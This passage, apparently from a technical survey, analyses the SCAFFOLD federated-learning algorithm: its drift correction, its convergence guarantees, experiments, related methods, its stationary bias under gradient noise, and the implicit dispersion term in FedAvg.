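In the first round, client 1 stays at its own optimum, 0, while client 2 moves almost to 1, so the average is 0.497 under both methods. In round 2 under FedAvg, client 1 moves back towards 0 and cancels much of client 2's progress. Under SCAFFOLD, client 1's gradient at 0.497 is 0.497 and its correction −c_1 + c is −0.497, so its corrected gradient is zero and it does not move. Client 2's correction is +0.497, which shifts the point where its corrected gradient is zero from 1 to 0.876. The average rises to 0.685.

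At x = 0.8 the clients' own gradients are 0.8 and −0.8. Once the control variates reach these values, both corrected gradients are zero and neither client moves. Client 1 happens never to move in this run, because it starts at its optimum and ηK = 1. In each round, FedAvg closes 82% of the distance to its fixed point, while SCAFFOLD closes 62% of the distance to the correct one, x = 0.8.

Option I also reaches 0.8, but it overshoots, passing through 0.497, 0.988, 0.925 and 0.765. Its control variates are gradients at the model that began the previous round, which are badly out of date after ten large local steps. Option II averages gradients over the whole local path, part of which lies closer to the current model.

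### What the theory guarantees

Karimireddy and colleagues assume that every client's loss is smooth with constant L, and that batch gradients are right on average with variance at most σ². They make no assumption about how the clients' losses are related. For strongly convex losses, with curvature at least μ, SCAFFOLD brings the expected excess loss below ε in a number of rounds of order

σ²/(μKSε) + L/μ + N/S

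ignoring logarithmic factors. The local learning rate must be at most of order 1/(KLη_g). They prove similar results for losses that are merely convex, and for non-convex losses, where the method finds a point with a small gradient.

The first term in SCAFFOLD's bound comes from batch noise, and averaging over more steps and more clients reduces it. The last term is the number of rounds the server needs to sample every client about once, which is 5 when it samples 20 of 100 clients per round. FedAvg's bound replaces this last term with a sampling term proportional to G²/ε, where G limits how much the clients' gradients differ. That term grows as the target error ε shrinks, even without batch noise, because each new sample of clients moves the model in a different direction.

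SCAFFOLD's convergence is independent of heterogeneity in the sense that neither the bound nor the limit on the learning rate includes G or any other measure of the difference between clients. The same guarantee therefore covers shuffled data and data sorted by class, but it does not imply that heterogeneous clients train as fast as identical ones.

The small learning rate removes much of the benefit of local steps, since K of them move a model about as far as one gradient step of size 1/L. If all clients take part and there is no batch noise, the bound becomes L/μ rounds, the same as for gradient descent with a single step per round. *Minibatch vs Local SGD for Heterogeneous Distributed Learning* (2020) points out that, with full participation, SCAFFOLD's guarantees never improve on those of mini-batch SGD. With client sampling, they are better in some regimes and worse in others.

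The limit is also very conservative. For the two-client example, the theorem allows η up to about 0.0002, but the run in the table converged with η = 0.1.

### The gain from similar Hessians

Local steps provably help SCAFFOLD when the clients' curvatures are alike. Suppose the control variates are exact at the server model, so that c_i = ∇f_i(x) and c = ∇f(x). If the losses are quadratic, with Hessians H_i for client i and H for the global loss, the corrected gradient at a local model y is exactly

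∇f(y) + (H_i − H)(y − x)

The clients' optima cancel, so two clients with equal Hessians would both take the ideal step, however far apart their optima were.

Let δ be the largest difference between a client's Hessian and the global one. For strongly convex quadratics with all clients taking part and no batch noise, Karimireddy and colleagues prove that SCAFFOLD needs a number of rounds of order

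L/(μK) + δ/μ

More local steps shrink the first term until K reaches about L/δ. Beyond that, extra steps only add computation. If L is 100 times δ, 100 local steps per round cut the number of rounds by a factor of about 50, ignoring constants. In the two-client example, δ is 1.5 and L is 4, so the theory predicts little gain beyond three local steps.

That proof covers only quadratics and a simplified version of the algorithm in which the control variates are always up to date. Tovmasvan, Hanzely and colleagues (2026), in *SCAFFOLD under Hessian Similarity*, extend the result to all smooth convex losses, with control variates that are one round old. They use a version of Option I that computes the new c_i on a random batch. Without batch noise, the excess loss after R rounds is at most of order

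(L/K + δ)D²/R

where D is the distance from the starting point to the optimum, and δ is now a root-mean-square difference over clients, so a single unusual client does less damage. They also construct losses on which the algorithm, run with a constant learning rate, does no better than this.

The improvement comes from bounding the clients' movement differently. The 2020 analysis limits how far a client may travel from the server model during a round, which forces ηK to be at most about 1/L. Tovmasyan and colleagues let clients travel far as long as they stay close to one another, since movement that all clients share is progress. Their analysis requires η ≤ 1/L for each step and ηK of at most about 1/(4δ) for the round. In the two-client example with K = 10, this raises the permitted learning rate to 0.016.

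The gain is less certain when only some clients take part. Tovmasvan and colleagues prove that if only the participating clients refresh their control variates, extra local steps can fail to give the full K-fold saving, even when all clients have identical losses. On CIFAR-10, SCAFFOLD beat mini-batch SGD when the clients held similar data, but not on a Dirichlet split with α = 0.1.

### The original experiments

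Karimireddy and colleagues first ran SGD, FedAvg and SCAFFOLD on two quadratic losses, with full-batch gradients, and set the gradient dissimilarity G to 1, 10 and 100. FedAvg became slower as either G or the number of local steps rose. SCAFFOLD was about twice as fast as SGD with two local steps and five times as fast with ten, and its curves were the same for every G.

They then used EMNIST, an extension of MNIST with handwritten letters, and divided it among 100 clients. For "s% similar" data, each client received s% of its examples at random and the rest from a list sorted by label. The server sampled 20 clients per round. SGD took one step per round on each client's full data, and the other methods took five steps per pass over the local data (epoch). Karimireddy and colleagues tuned the local learning rate for each algorithm and used Option II for SCAFFOLD. The table gives the number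 of rounds that logistic regression, a convex problem, needed to reach 50% test accuracy.

| Method | Epochs per round | 0% similar (sorted) | 10% similar | 100% similar (shuffled) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | one full-batch step | 317 | 365 | 416 |
| FedAvg | 1 | 258 | 74 | 83 |
| FedAvg | 5 | 428 | 34 | 10 |
| FedAvg | 20 | over 1,000 | 18 | 4 |
| SCAFFOLD | 1 | 77 | 62 | 60 |
| SCAFFOLD | 5 | 152 | 20 | 10 |
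| SCAFFOLD | 20 | 266 | 11 | 4 |

On sorted data, SCAFFOLD needed fewer rounds than FedAvg and SGD at every setting, so the correction helped. But it did best with one local epoch and took more than three times as many rounds with 20. Heterogeneity therefore still limited how much local work was useful, as the Hessian bound predicts.

SCAFFOLD sends twice as much data per round as FedAvg, so counting rounds also understates its communication. On sorted data with one epoch, SCAFFOLD's 77 rounds send as much data as 154 rounds of FedAvg, which needed 258. At 10% similarity with 20 epochs, its 11 rounds send as much as 22 rounds of FedAvg, which needed only 18. In these experiments the correction saved bandwidth when the clients' data were almost completely different, and mostly did not otherwise.

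Sampling fewer clients slowed both methods. With five epochs per round on sorted data, SCAFFOLD reached 45% accuracy in 143 rounds with 20 clients per round and 790 with one. FedAvg needed 179 rounds with 20 clients and more than 1,000 with one.

The only neural network in the paper has two fully connected layers. After 1,000 rounds on sorted data, its best test accuracy was 76.6% with SGD, 78.7% with FedAvg and 80.1% with SCAFFOLD. At 10% similarity, the figures were 76.4%, 82.8% and 84.2%. Karimireddy and colleagues call these results preliminary and say that drawing conclusions would require much more extensive experiments. SCAFFOLD has since had considerable problems with larger networks.

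### Ancestors and relatives

SCAFFOLD adapts variance reduction, a technique from single-machine training. In SGD, the gradient from one random example differs from the full gradient even at the optimum, so with a constant learning rate the model never settles. SVRG (2013) periodically computes the full gradient at a snapshot of the model. At each step it takes a random example's gradient, subtracts that example's gradient at the snapshot and adds the full gradient there. SAGA (2014) replaces the snapshot with a table of the last gradient computed for each example. In SCAFFOLD, clients take the place of examples, and each c_i is an entry in the table. Karimireddy and colleagues show that SCAFFOLD with Option I is exactly SAGA when the server samples one client per round and that client takes one step with its full-batch gradient.

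Later methods correct drift in several ways, and the table compares their fixed points when gradients are exact. "Yes, once the stored gradients are right" means that the method stays at the optimum only if the clients' stored vectors have also converged.

| Method | What changes the local step | Is the true optimum a fixed point? | Vectors sent each way per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | nothing | in general no | 1 |
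| FedProx | a pull towards the server model | in general no | 1 |
| SCAFFOLD | stored gradients | yes, once the stored gradients are right | 2 |
| FedDyn | a stored gradient and a pull | yes, once the stored gradients are right | 1 |
| FedLin | gradients at the current server model | yes | 2 |
| Scaffnew | stored drift | yes, once the stored gradients are right | 1 |
| FedRed | gradients at the last shared model and two pulls | yes | 2 |

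FedProx adds the penalty (λ/2)‖y − x‖² to each client's loss. Li, Sahu and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks*, partly so that the server can safely use unfinished work from slow devices. The penalty's gradient is zero at the server model, so a client that starts at the global optimum still moves away if its own loss has a non-zero gradient there. In the two-client example, with clients that minimise their penalised losses exactly, FedProx settles at 0.615 for λ = 1 and at 0.759 for λ = 10. A stronger penalty gives a better answer but slower progress.

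FedDyn adds a linear term to that penalty, which subtracts the client's gradient at its last local model. *Federated Learning Based on Dynamic Regularization* (Acar, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) shows that if the local models converge, they converge to a point where the global gradient is zero. On CIFAR-10 with a Dirichlet split of α = 0.3, FedDyn reached 80.7% accuracy after sending as much data as 232 rounds of FedAvg. SCAFFOLD needed the equivalent of 594 rounds, and FedAvg needed 863.

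FedLin uses SCAFFOLD's step but computes the gradients at the current server model, which requires a second exchange between clients and server in every round. Mitra and colleagues chose this design because out-of-date control variates can push SCAFFOLD off the optimum. If SCAFFOLD starts the two-client example at the optimum, 0.8, with its control variates at zero, it moves to 0.639, 0.683 and 0.736 before returning. FedLin would stay at 0.8, and from 0 it goes to 0.900, 0.788 and 0.802. FedLin also gives each client a learning rate inversely proportional to its number of local steps, so that fast devices do not drift further than slow ones. For strongly convex losses, its guaranteed convergence rate matches that of gradient descent up to a constant, and Mitra and colleagues construct simple quadratics on which extra local steps bring no improvement.

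ProxSkip is a general method for skipping a slow operation at most steps, and Scaffnew is its federated form, where that operation is averaging. After each local step, a shared coin flip makes the clients communicate with probability p. Each client stores a vector h_i, which corresponds to SCAFFOLD's c_i − c. When the clients communicate, each adds (p/η)(average model − its own model) to h_i. With all clients participating and η_g = 1, SCAFFOLD with Option II makes the same updates, except that its rounds have a fixed length of K = 1/p steps.

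But Scaffnew's guarantee is much stronger. Mishchenko and colleagues allow η = 1/L however long the rounds are, and prove that for strongly convex losses Scaffnew needs a number of rounds proportional to √κ instead of κ, where κ = L/μ. For κ = 10,000 that means on the order of 100 rounds, with about 100 local steps in each, where gradient descent needs 10,000 rounds. The proof doesn't assume that clients are similar, but it requires all of them to take part in every round. In their logistic regression tests, SCAFFOLD with a tuned learning rate converged as fast as Scaffnew, which is further evidence that SCAFFOLD performs better than its own theory guarantees.

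Jiang, Rodomanov and Stich (2024) point out in *Federated Optimization with Doubly Regularized Drift Correction* that SCAFFOLD's correction amounts to adding a linear term to each client's loss, and the result may have no minimum. If the client's loss f_i is linear, for example, the client can move away without limit as it takes more local steps. Their method, doubly regularised drift correction (FedRed), adds one penalty that holds the local model near the last shared model and another that holds it near its own previous position. For convex losses and exact gradients, FedRed needs about L/δ times fewer rounds than gradient descent, for the same total number of gradient computations.

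The fixed points in the table are for exact gradients. When SCAFFOLD's clients use random batches and a constant learning rate, the model keeps fluctuating, and *Scaffold with Stochastic Gradients* (2025) analyses the distribution it converges to.

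## What error is left after SCAFFOLD's correction?

Like ordinary SGD, SCAFFOLD with random batches and a constant learning rate η keeps fluctuating around the optimum instead of settling there. On the loss ax²/2, with gradient noise of variance σ², SGD eventually varies around the minimum with variance of about ησ²/(2a). A smaller η reduces this variance but slows training.

A model that keeps fluctuating around a point has two kinds of error. Variance is its scatter around its long-run average, and bias is the distance from that average to the optimum. Averaging the models from many rounds reduces the variance but not the bias.

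### The model and its control variates as one process

*Scaffold with Stochastic Gradients* treats SCAFFOLD as a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on its current one. The state has to include every client's control variate as well as the model, because both affect the next round. The analysis assumes strongly convex, smooth losses, full client participation, Option II control variates and a server step size of 1.

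The proof compares two copies of SCAFFOLD that start from different states but draw the same random batches. Each round multiplies the expected squared distance between the copies by at most (1 − ημ/4)^K, provided that η ≤ 1/(2L) and ηK(L + μ) ≤ 1. Any two copies therefore converge, so the process has a single stationary distribution, which is a distribution over models and control variates that another round leaves unchanged. SCAFFOLD converges to it from any starting point, and in fewer rounds when K is larger.

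In this distribution, each control variate still has a variance of about σ²/K, because Option II averages K noisy gradients. Neither a smaller η nor more clients would reduce this variance. But the errors of different clients largely cancel when the server averages the models. The variance of the shared model is at most of order ησ²/(Nμ), plus terms with higher powers of η that do not shrink with N.

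### How far more clients help

In federated learning with N clients, each client should need to compute only about 1/N as many gradients as it would alone, which is called linear speed-up. Karimireddy and colleagues proved this for SCAFFOLD using a large server step and very small local steps, which essentially turns the method into mini-batch SGD. *Scaffold with Stochastic Gradients* proves it without a separate server step. Doubling N halves the noise in the average, so η can double and K can halve without changing the error or the progress per round.

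To bring the mean squared error of the model down to ε², SCAFFOLD then needs a number of rounds of order (L/μ) × max(1, δ/μ) × log(1/ε), where δ is again the root-mean-square Hessian difference, here measured at the optimum. On heterogeneous clients, FedAvg's number of rounds grows like a power of 1/ε. The result requires ηKLδ to be at most of order μ, and it holds only up to a maximum number of clients, of order

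min( (μ/(Qε))^(2/3), √(Lμ)/(Qε) )

where Q bounds the third derivative of the losses, the rate at which their curvature changes. For quadratic losses Q = 0, so there is no maximum. Mangold, Samsonov and colleagues (2024), in *SCAFFLSA*, had already shown linear speed-up for that case.

Experiments on synthetic data matched this pattern. Half the clients held data from one source and half from another, and each took 100 local steps per round with η = 0.05. In linear regression, which has a quadratic loss, SCAFFOLD's final error kept falling as the number of clients rose from 10 to 10,000. In logistic regression, it stopped falling beyond 1,000 clients. SCAFFOLD had a lower error than FedAvg in every run.

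### Bias with identical clients

The improvement stops partly because SCAFFOLD's long-run average is not exactly the optimum, even when every client has the same loss. *Scaffold with Stochastic Gradients* showed that this bias is proportional to η/N, up to terms of higher order in η. *Characterizing Client-Independent Stationary Bias for SCAFFOLD and FedAvg in Federated Learning* (Tang and Peng, 2026) derived the next term exactly.

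Suppose the clients share a loss f with one parameter and its minimum at 0. Let f'' and f''' be its second and third derivatives there, so that f''' is the rate at which the curvature changes, and let every gradient carry independent noise of variance σ². For a fixed K of at least 2, the average of SCAFFOLD's model is then

−f'''σ²η/(4f''²N) − (f'''σ²η²/f'') × (K − 1)(5K − 1)/(12K)

up to a remainder of order η²/N + η³. More clients shrink the first term. The second term does not depend on N, and for large K it grows in proportion to K. FedAvg has the same first term, but in its second term the last factor is (K − 1)/4. With identical clients SCAFFOLD therefore has the larger bias, since it has no drift to correct and its control variates only add noise.

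The formula comes from a balance. In the stationary distribution, the server model does not change on average over a round. The corrections c − c_i sum to zero over the clients, so the gradients at the local models must average to zero by themselves. Near the minimum, the gradient at a local model y is about f''y + f'''y²/2, which gives

average of y = −(f'''/(2f'')) × average of y²

Noise makes the average of y² positive, so the average of y is nonzero unless f''' is zero. To this accuracy, the server model has the same average as the local models. Fluctuations in the server model add ησ²/(2f''N) to the average of y², and fresh noise adds hη²σ² after h local steps. SCAFFOLD adds another h²η²σ²/K, because a client repeats the same error in its control variate at every step of the round. Averaging these contributions over the K steps gives both terms of the bias.

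The minus sign means noise shifts the average towards the side where the curvature is lower. If f''' is positive, the curvature is higher to the right of the minimum than to the left. Noise pushes the model equally often in both directions, but the gradient pulls it back harder from the right, so it spends more time on the left.

For example, the loss with gradient f'(x) = 2x + ln cosh x has curvature that rises from 1 on the far left to 3 on the far right, with f'' = 2 and f''' = 1 at the minimum. If η = 0.01 and the noise is +10 or −10 with equal probability, so that σ = 10, the part of the bias that depends on N is −0.0625/N. The table gives the rest of the bias, which is independent of N.

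| Local steps K | FedAvg | SCAFFOLD |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.0013 | −0.0019 |
| 5 | −0.0050 | −0.0080 |
| 10 | −0.0113 | −0.0184 |
| 20 | −0.0238 | −0.0392 |

These values are approximate and become less accurate as ηKf'' grows (it is 0.4 in the last row). With 10 local steps, the part of SCAFFOLD's bias that doesn't depend on the number of clients is already the larger part with four clients. The server model's standard deviation is about 0.5/√N with N clients, or 0.16 with 10, so the bias hardly matters when there are few clients. Beyond about 740 clients, the bias exceeds the standard deviation, and adding clients does little to reduce the total error.

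With many parameters, the second term moves the average towards points where the curvature, weighted by the noise in each direction, is lower. Tang and Peng tested this with a loss for which one choice of noise makes the effects of different directions cancel. With that noise, the extra bias from control variates was zero to within measurement error. It changed sign, as predicted, when they shifted the noise from one direction to the other. In a separate simulation with K = 2, 4 and 8, the extra bias was within 0.3% of the value the formula predicts.

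They also trained logistic regression on a9a, a standard classification dataset, with the same loss for every client. In a single SCAFFOLD model, the bias made up about 0.5% of the squared parameter error. Averaging the models over a long stretch of training removed most of the variance, which raised the bias's share to 68%. SCAFFOLD's averaged parameters were further from the optimum than FedAvg's, but this had little practical effect, and its loss on held-out data was about 0.00003 lower.

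The loss here has only one minimum, so the bias is a small, fixed displacement. In networks with many equally good solutions, noise can also move the model a long way towards flatter ones.

### Heterogeneity bias against noise bias

Tang and Peng's result also covers clients with different optima but equal curvature. If client i has the loss f(x) + b_i x, where the b_i average to zero, the global loss is still f. The control variates cancel the b_i completely, so SCAFFOLD's model has exactly the same stationary distribution as with identical clients.

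FedAvg does not absorb them. The b_i move its local models apart, which adds h²η²V to the average of y² after h steps, where V is the gradient dissimilarity (here the mean of b_i²). SCAFFOLD has h²η²σ²/K in the same place. The correction thus replaces V with σ²/K, and it lowers the bias when

V > σ²/K

In the example with 10 local steps, SCAFFOLD's client-independent bias is smaller in magnitude than FedAvg's when V is above the threshold of 10. At V = 25, the bias is about −0.029 for FedAvg and −0.018 for SCAFFOLD. At V = 1, it is about −0.012 for FedAvg and still −0.018 for SCAFFOLD.

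Clients usually differ in curvature too, and then FedAvg's error is generally proportional to η, while SCAFFOLD's client-independent bias is proportional to η². With quadratic losses and additive noise, each method's average settles where it would with exact gradients, so SCAFFOLD has no bias. SCAFFOLD removes the bias caused by heterogeneity but keeps one caused by noise, which is smaller unless the clients are nearly alike or their batches are very noisy.

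### When SCAFFOLD needs fewer rounds

How quickly SCAFFOLD reaches its stationary distribution also matters. For quadratic losses, *A Sharper Analysis of Scaffold on Quadratics* (2025) proves convergence for any number of local steps and shows that the speed depends separately on each eigenspace of the Hessian (a set of directions with the same curvature).

If all clients have the same Hessian, SCAFFOLD's average error shrinks at the same rate as FedAvg's in every direction, so local steps speed up both methods equally. On quadratics, SCAFFOLD's advantage over FedAvg therefore depends on clients having different Hessians.

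For non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks, Karimireddy and colleagues' general guarantee only matches that of mini-batch SGD. *Revisiting LocalSGD and SCAFFOLD*, by Luo, Stich and colleagues (2025), proves the first speed-up for SCAFFOLD on non-convex losses that need not be quadratic. They analyse a simplified version that computes fresh control variates at the shared model in one round and takes corrected local steps in the next. The table gives their bounds on the average squared gradient over R rounds, omitting the term √(LΔσ²/(NKR)) that all three methods share.

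| Method | Bound, ignoring constants |
|---|---|
| Mini-batch SGD | LΔ/R |
| FedAvg | (L/K + w)Δ/R + (LΔ/R)^(2/3) × (G²)^(1/3) + (LΔ/R)^(2/3) × (σ²/K)^(1/3) |
| SCAFFOLD | (L/K + √(Lδ) + w)Δ/R + (LΔ/R)^(2/3) × (σ²/K)^(1/3) |

Here Δ is the initial excess loss, G² again bounds the gradient dissimilarity V(x), and δ now covers all models, not just the optimum. Adding w‖x‖²/2 to each client loss would make it convex, so the constant w measures how far the losses are from convex.

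SCAFFOLD's bound is better than mini-batch SGD's when the Hessians are similar, the losses are nearly convex and the noise is low. If L is 100 times δ, w is 0 and K is 100, the term proportional to Δ/R is about nine times smaller. Tovmasvan and colleagues later proved a bound for convex losses with δ in place of √(Lδ). But the noise term cancels the gain unless K exceeds about σ²R/(LΔ), so training for more rounds needs more local steps per round.

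Tovmasvan and colleagues constructed convex losses on which SCAFFOLD, with a constant learning rate, has an error similar to this noise term that averaging over clients does not reduce, so the term is not just a weakness of the proofs. Some of these losses are steeper on one side of the minimum, so noise moves every client towards the flatter side, as in the one-parameter example. The curvature jumps at the minimum, so Q is not finite and the linear speed-up result does not apply. When noise dominates, their guarantee for SCAFFOLD requires about N times as many gradients per client as the guarantee for mini-batch SGD.

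SCAFFOLD's bound drops the G² term in FedAvg's bound and adds √(Lδ)Δ/R, which shrinks faster as R grows. Both bounds keep a noise term of the same form as the dropped term, with σ²/K in place of G². If G² is much larger than σ²/K, dropping the G² term greatly improves the bound in long training. If G² is smaller, the noise term dominates and the bounds differ much less. Luo and colleagues derive this comparison from bounds on progress over a limited number of rounds, and it has the same threshold as the stationary bias.

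## Does drift add a hidden penalty to the loss?

The surrogate loss that Charles and Konečný derived for FedAvg is exact only for quadratic losses. For other smooth losses, we can use backward error analysis, an approximate method from the numerical solution of differential equations. It finds a modified loss whose smooth descent path passes almost exactly through the steps an algorithm takes. Any terms in the modified loss besides f are implicit penalties or rewards that influence training.

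Two groups used expansions of this kind to compare FedAvg with SCAFFOLD. Their algebra is the same, but their conclusions sound opposite. Lim and colleagues concluded that drift adds a harmful term to the loss and that SCAFFOLD removes it. Dandi, Barba and Jaggi (2021), in *Implicit Gradient Alignment in Distributed and Federated Learning*, concluded that SCAFFOLD adds a helpful term that FedAvg lacks.

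### The modified loss of gradient descent

Gradient flow turns continuously as the gradient changes, while a step of gradient descent goes in a straight line along the gradient at its starting point. Up to terms of order η³, the flow that starts at x reaches, after time η,

x − η∇f + (η²/2)H∇f

where H is the Hessian at x. Gradient descent ends at x − η∇f, without the last term. To make the flow land there too, we can add a small extra loss to f, chosen so that its gradient is (η/2)H∇f and cancels that term. The gradient of ‖∇f‖² is 2H∇f, so the extra loss is (η/4)‖∇f‖², and the modified loss of gradient descent is

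f + (η/4)‖∇f‖²

This is the penalty on large gradients that Barrett and Dherin used to explain why larger learning rates lead to flatter solutions. They proved that one step of gradient descent differs from gradient flow on f by order η², but from gradient flow on the modified loss by only order η³. For a loss with curvature 4 and η = 0.1, a step multiplies the distance to the minimum by 0.6. Gradient flow multiplies it by 0.670 on f and by 0.619 on the modified loss.

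Smith and colleagues extended the method to an epoch of SGD, in which the model sees every batch once in random order. The second-order terms now depend on the order of the batches. But any order is as likely as its reverse, and averaging the two turns the terms into the gradient of a single function. The modified loss that results is

f + (η/4)‖∇f‖² + (η/4) × (variance of the batch gradients around ∇f)

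Ordinary SGD therefore favours regions where the batches agree about which way to go.

### One round of federated averaging to second order

Let g_i and H_i be client i's gradient and Hessian at the model x that starts the round, and let g and H be their means over clients. Suppose for now that clients use all their data at each step. After k local steps client i is at about x − kηg_i, and its gradient there is about g_i − kηH_i g_i. Adding up K steps gives

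y_i = x − Kηg_i + (η²K(K−1)/2) H_i g_i

up to order η³, because 0 + 1 + ... + (K−1) is K(K−1)/2. The same calculation for K central steps on the global loss gives

x − Kηg + (η²K(K−1)/2) Hg

The server averages the y_i. The first-order terms then agree, and the difference between the two results is

FedAvg − K central steps = (η²K(K−1)/2) × (mean of H_i g_i − Hg)

The bracket is the covariance between the clients' curvatures and their gradients, which also determined FedAvg's fixed point for quadratic losses. It is also exactly half the gradient of the gradient dissimilarity V. Therefore

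FedAvg − K central steps = +(η²K(K−1)/4) ∇V

Because of the plus sign, each round of FedAvg moves the model slightly uphill on V. To this order, the round equals K central steps on the loss

f − (η(K−1)/4) V

Drift does add a hidden term to the loss, but the term is a reward rather than a penalty, and it favours models at which the clients' gradients differ. Lim and colleagues call it the dispersion term. It is zero at K = 1 and grows linearly with K, the number of local steps. Ordinary SGD with single-client batches penalises the same disagreement with coefficient η/4, and FedAvg's reward is K − 1 times as strong.

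The sign makes sense in the two-client example, with f_1 = x²/2 and f_2 = 4(x − 1)²/2. Local steps leave the average too far from the second client's optimum. Moving away from that optimum increases the size of the second client's gradient by 4 per unit of distance and decreases the first client's by only 1, so the gradients move further apart.

### Checking the formula on two clients

For these clients V(x) = ((4 − 3x)/2)², which is 0.64 at the global optimum, 0.8, and has slope −2.4 there. With η = 0.1 and K = 2, the formula predicts that a round of FedAvg starting at 0.8 will move the model by 0.005 × (−2.4) = −0.012. The clients end the round at 0.648 and 0.928, which average to 0.788, exactly as predicted. The prediction is always exact for quadratic losses with K = 2 because there are no higher-order terms.

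Over many rounds FedAvg settles at 0.771, where V has risen to 0.71. To compare this with the modified loss, we need the version relative to gradient flow,

f + (η/4)‖∇f‖² − (η(K−1)/4) V

whose minimum is at 0.778. The small gap arises because the flow on the modified loss matches each round only to second order.

Mangold, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Refined Analysis of Federated Averaging's Bias and Federated Richardson-Romberg Extrapolation*, give independent confirmation that does not use a modified loss. They study FedAvg as a map from one round's model to the next, and they extend the small-step formula for its fixed point from quadratic losses to other strongly convex ones. With exact gradients,

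fixed point − x* = (η(K−1)/2) × H⁻¹ × mean of (H_i − H)g_i

up to order η²K², with every derivative taken at x*. The mean on the right is again half of ∇V, so this is the shift that the dispersion term produces, to first order. In the example it gives 0.776.

### One identity, two baselines

Lim and colleagues derived the modified loss with random batches, using Smith and colleagues' averaging over batch orders on each client. Let S be the variance of the batch gradients around their own client's gradient, averaged over clients. For FedAvg they obtain

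f − (ηK/4) V + (η/4) × (mean squared norm of all the batch gradients)

The mean squared norm equals ‖∇f‖² + V + S, so it returns one unit of (η/4)V, and the net coefficient of V is −η(K−1)/4, as above. For SCAFFOLD with full participation, they obtain

f + (η/4)‖∇f‖² + (η/4) S

which has no V term at all. The reason is simple. If the control variates are exact at the start of the round, every client is at about x − kηg after k steps, having moved in the common direction. Its corrected gradient there is about g − kηH_i g, and averaging over clients replaces H_i with H. A round of SCAFFOLD therefore equals K central steps up to order η³. In practice the control variates are a round old, which changes client i's step by an amount proportional to (H − H_i)g. These changes average to zero over the clients, so to second order the age of the control variates does not matter.

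Dandi and colleagues compared SCAFFOLD with FedAvg directly. Their theorem is

SCAFFOLD − FedAvg = −(η²K(K−1)/4) ∇V

Dandi and colleagues read this as an implicit regulariser that aligns the clients' gradients, in addition to SCAFFOLD's known effect on convergence. It is the FedAvg identity with the sign reversed, because SCAFFOLD matches K central steps to this order. Lim and colleagues compared FedAvg with the loss it should minimise and found an unwanted reward for disagreement between clients. Dandi and colleagues used FedAvg itself as the baseline, so the absence of that reward in SCAFFOLD appeared as a penalty.

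K central steps are the baseline that best isolates drift. Compared with that baseline, SCAFFOLD adds no hidden term to the loss, while drift adds one that rewards larger V. We can't tell from the algebra whether this reward makes models better or worse on new data.

Dandi and colleagues argue that rewarding disagreement between clients' gradients makes models generalise worse. If the gradients point the same way, a step that lowers one client's loss also lowers the others', and is then more likely to lower the loss on examples outside the training set. Rewarding disagreement would push training towards models where lowering one client's loss raises the others'. This argument is plausible but not proved, so the evidence for it has to come from experiments.

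### Other ways to change the term

Like SCAFFOLD, FedSAM can cancel the reward. It is based on sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which computes each gradient at a point slightly uphill, x + ε∇f(x). To first order, this adds the penalty (ε/2)‖∇f‖² to the loss. In FedSAM each client does the same with its own batch gradients, so the penalty applies to the clients' individual gradients, whose mean squared norm includes V. Lim and colleagues conclude that FedSAM partly cancels the dispersion term, and cancels it fully when ε reaches about ηK/2. On this account, some of FedSAM's benefit on heterogeneous data does not come from finding flat minima.

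Dandi and colleagues designed a method, federated gradient alignment (FedGA), that lets the user choose the strength of the penalty on V. Penalising V directly would require its gradient, which involves every client's Hessian. FedGA avoids this with a displacement. At the start of a round, client i moves from x to

x + β(g_i − g)

and then takes its K local steps as usual. Its gradient at the displaced point is about g_i + βH_i(g_i − g). Averaged over clients, the extra part is (β/2)∇V, so the displacement adds the penalty (β/2)V for the price of an ordinary gradient. The displacements sum to zero over the clients, so nobody has to undo them at the end of the round.

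In the two-client example, the displacement starts each client further from its own optimum. With β = 0.05 and the model at 0.8, the first client starts at 0.84 and the second at 0.76. After two local steps the average is 0.797, compared with 0.788 for FedAvg. With β = 0.1 the average is 0.806, which is past the global optimum, toward lower V.

SCAFFOLD makes the same displacement gradually. Before local step k + 1, its corrections have moved client i by kη(g_i − g), which averages η(K−1)/2 · (g_i − g) over the round. FedGA with β = η(K−1)/2 therefore matches SCAFFOLD to second order. Dandi and colleagues prefer a single displacement because it affects all local steps equally, while SCAFFOLD's grows during the round. However, FedGA needs an extra exchange in every round to compute g, and β must be tuned.

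The table lists the coefficients of the three hidden terms for each method. Central SGD here processes the same batches one at a time, and each batch comes from a single client.

| Method | ‖∇f‖² | V (between clients) | S (within clients) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central gradient descent | η/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Central SGD | η/4 | η/4 | η/4 |
| FedAvg | η/4 | −η(K−1)/4 | η/4 |
| SCAFFOLD | η/4 | 0 | η/4 |
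| FedSAM | η/4 + ε/2 | ε/2 − η(K−1)/4 | η/4 + ε/2 |
| FedGA | η/4 | β/2 − η(K−1)/4 | η/4 |

Every method that uses random batches penalises disagreement between batches on the same client. FedAvg therefore keeps this part of SGD's implicit regularisation and loses only the part that penalises disagreement between clients.

### What happens when the term is removed

Lim and colleagues tested the dispersion term by subtracting it. At the start of each round, their modified FedAvg computes the gradients of ‖∇f_i‖² and ‖∇f‖². After the local steps, each client subtracts (η²K²/4)(∇‖∇f_i‖² − ∇‖∇f‖²) from its model. Averaged over clients, this correction is (η²K²/4)∇V.

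The experiments used small convolutional networks on MNIST, with a Dirichlet split of α = 0.2, and on FEMNIST. Clients trained for five local epochs per round with a learning rate of 0.001 and no momentum, for 1,000 rounds on MNIST and 2,000 on FEMNIST. Without the dispersion term, FedAvg converged faster and reached higher test accuracy, and its curves almost matched those of SCAFFOLD and SGD. Its gradient dissimilarity at the start of each round was also much lower, as the theory predicts.

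They ran a similar test with FedSAM on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. Under normal training, ε stayed below ηK/2, and FedSAM did better than FedAvg but worse than SCAFFOLD. At round 200 on MNIST and round 300 on Fashion-MNIST, they raised ε to ηK/2. Training then sped up and gradient dissimilarity fell.

These experiments are good evidence that the term exists and slows FedAvg down when the learning rate is very small. They are weaker evidence about regularisation, because every method trained for the same number of rounds, and a method that optimises faster will usually reach higher test accuracy in that time. Lim and colleagues also did not run the converse test of adding the reward to central training to see whether its results then resemble FedAvg's.

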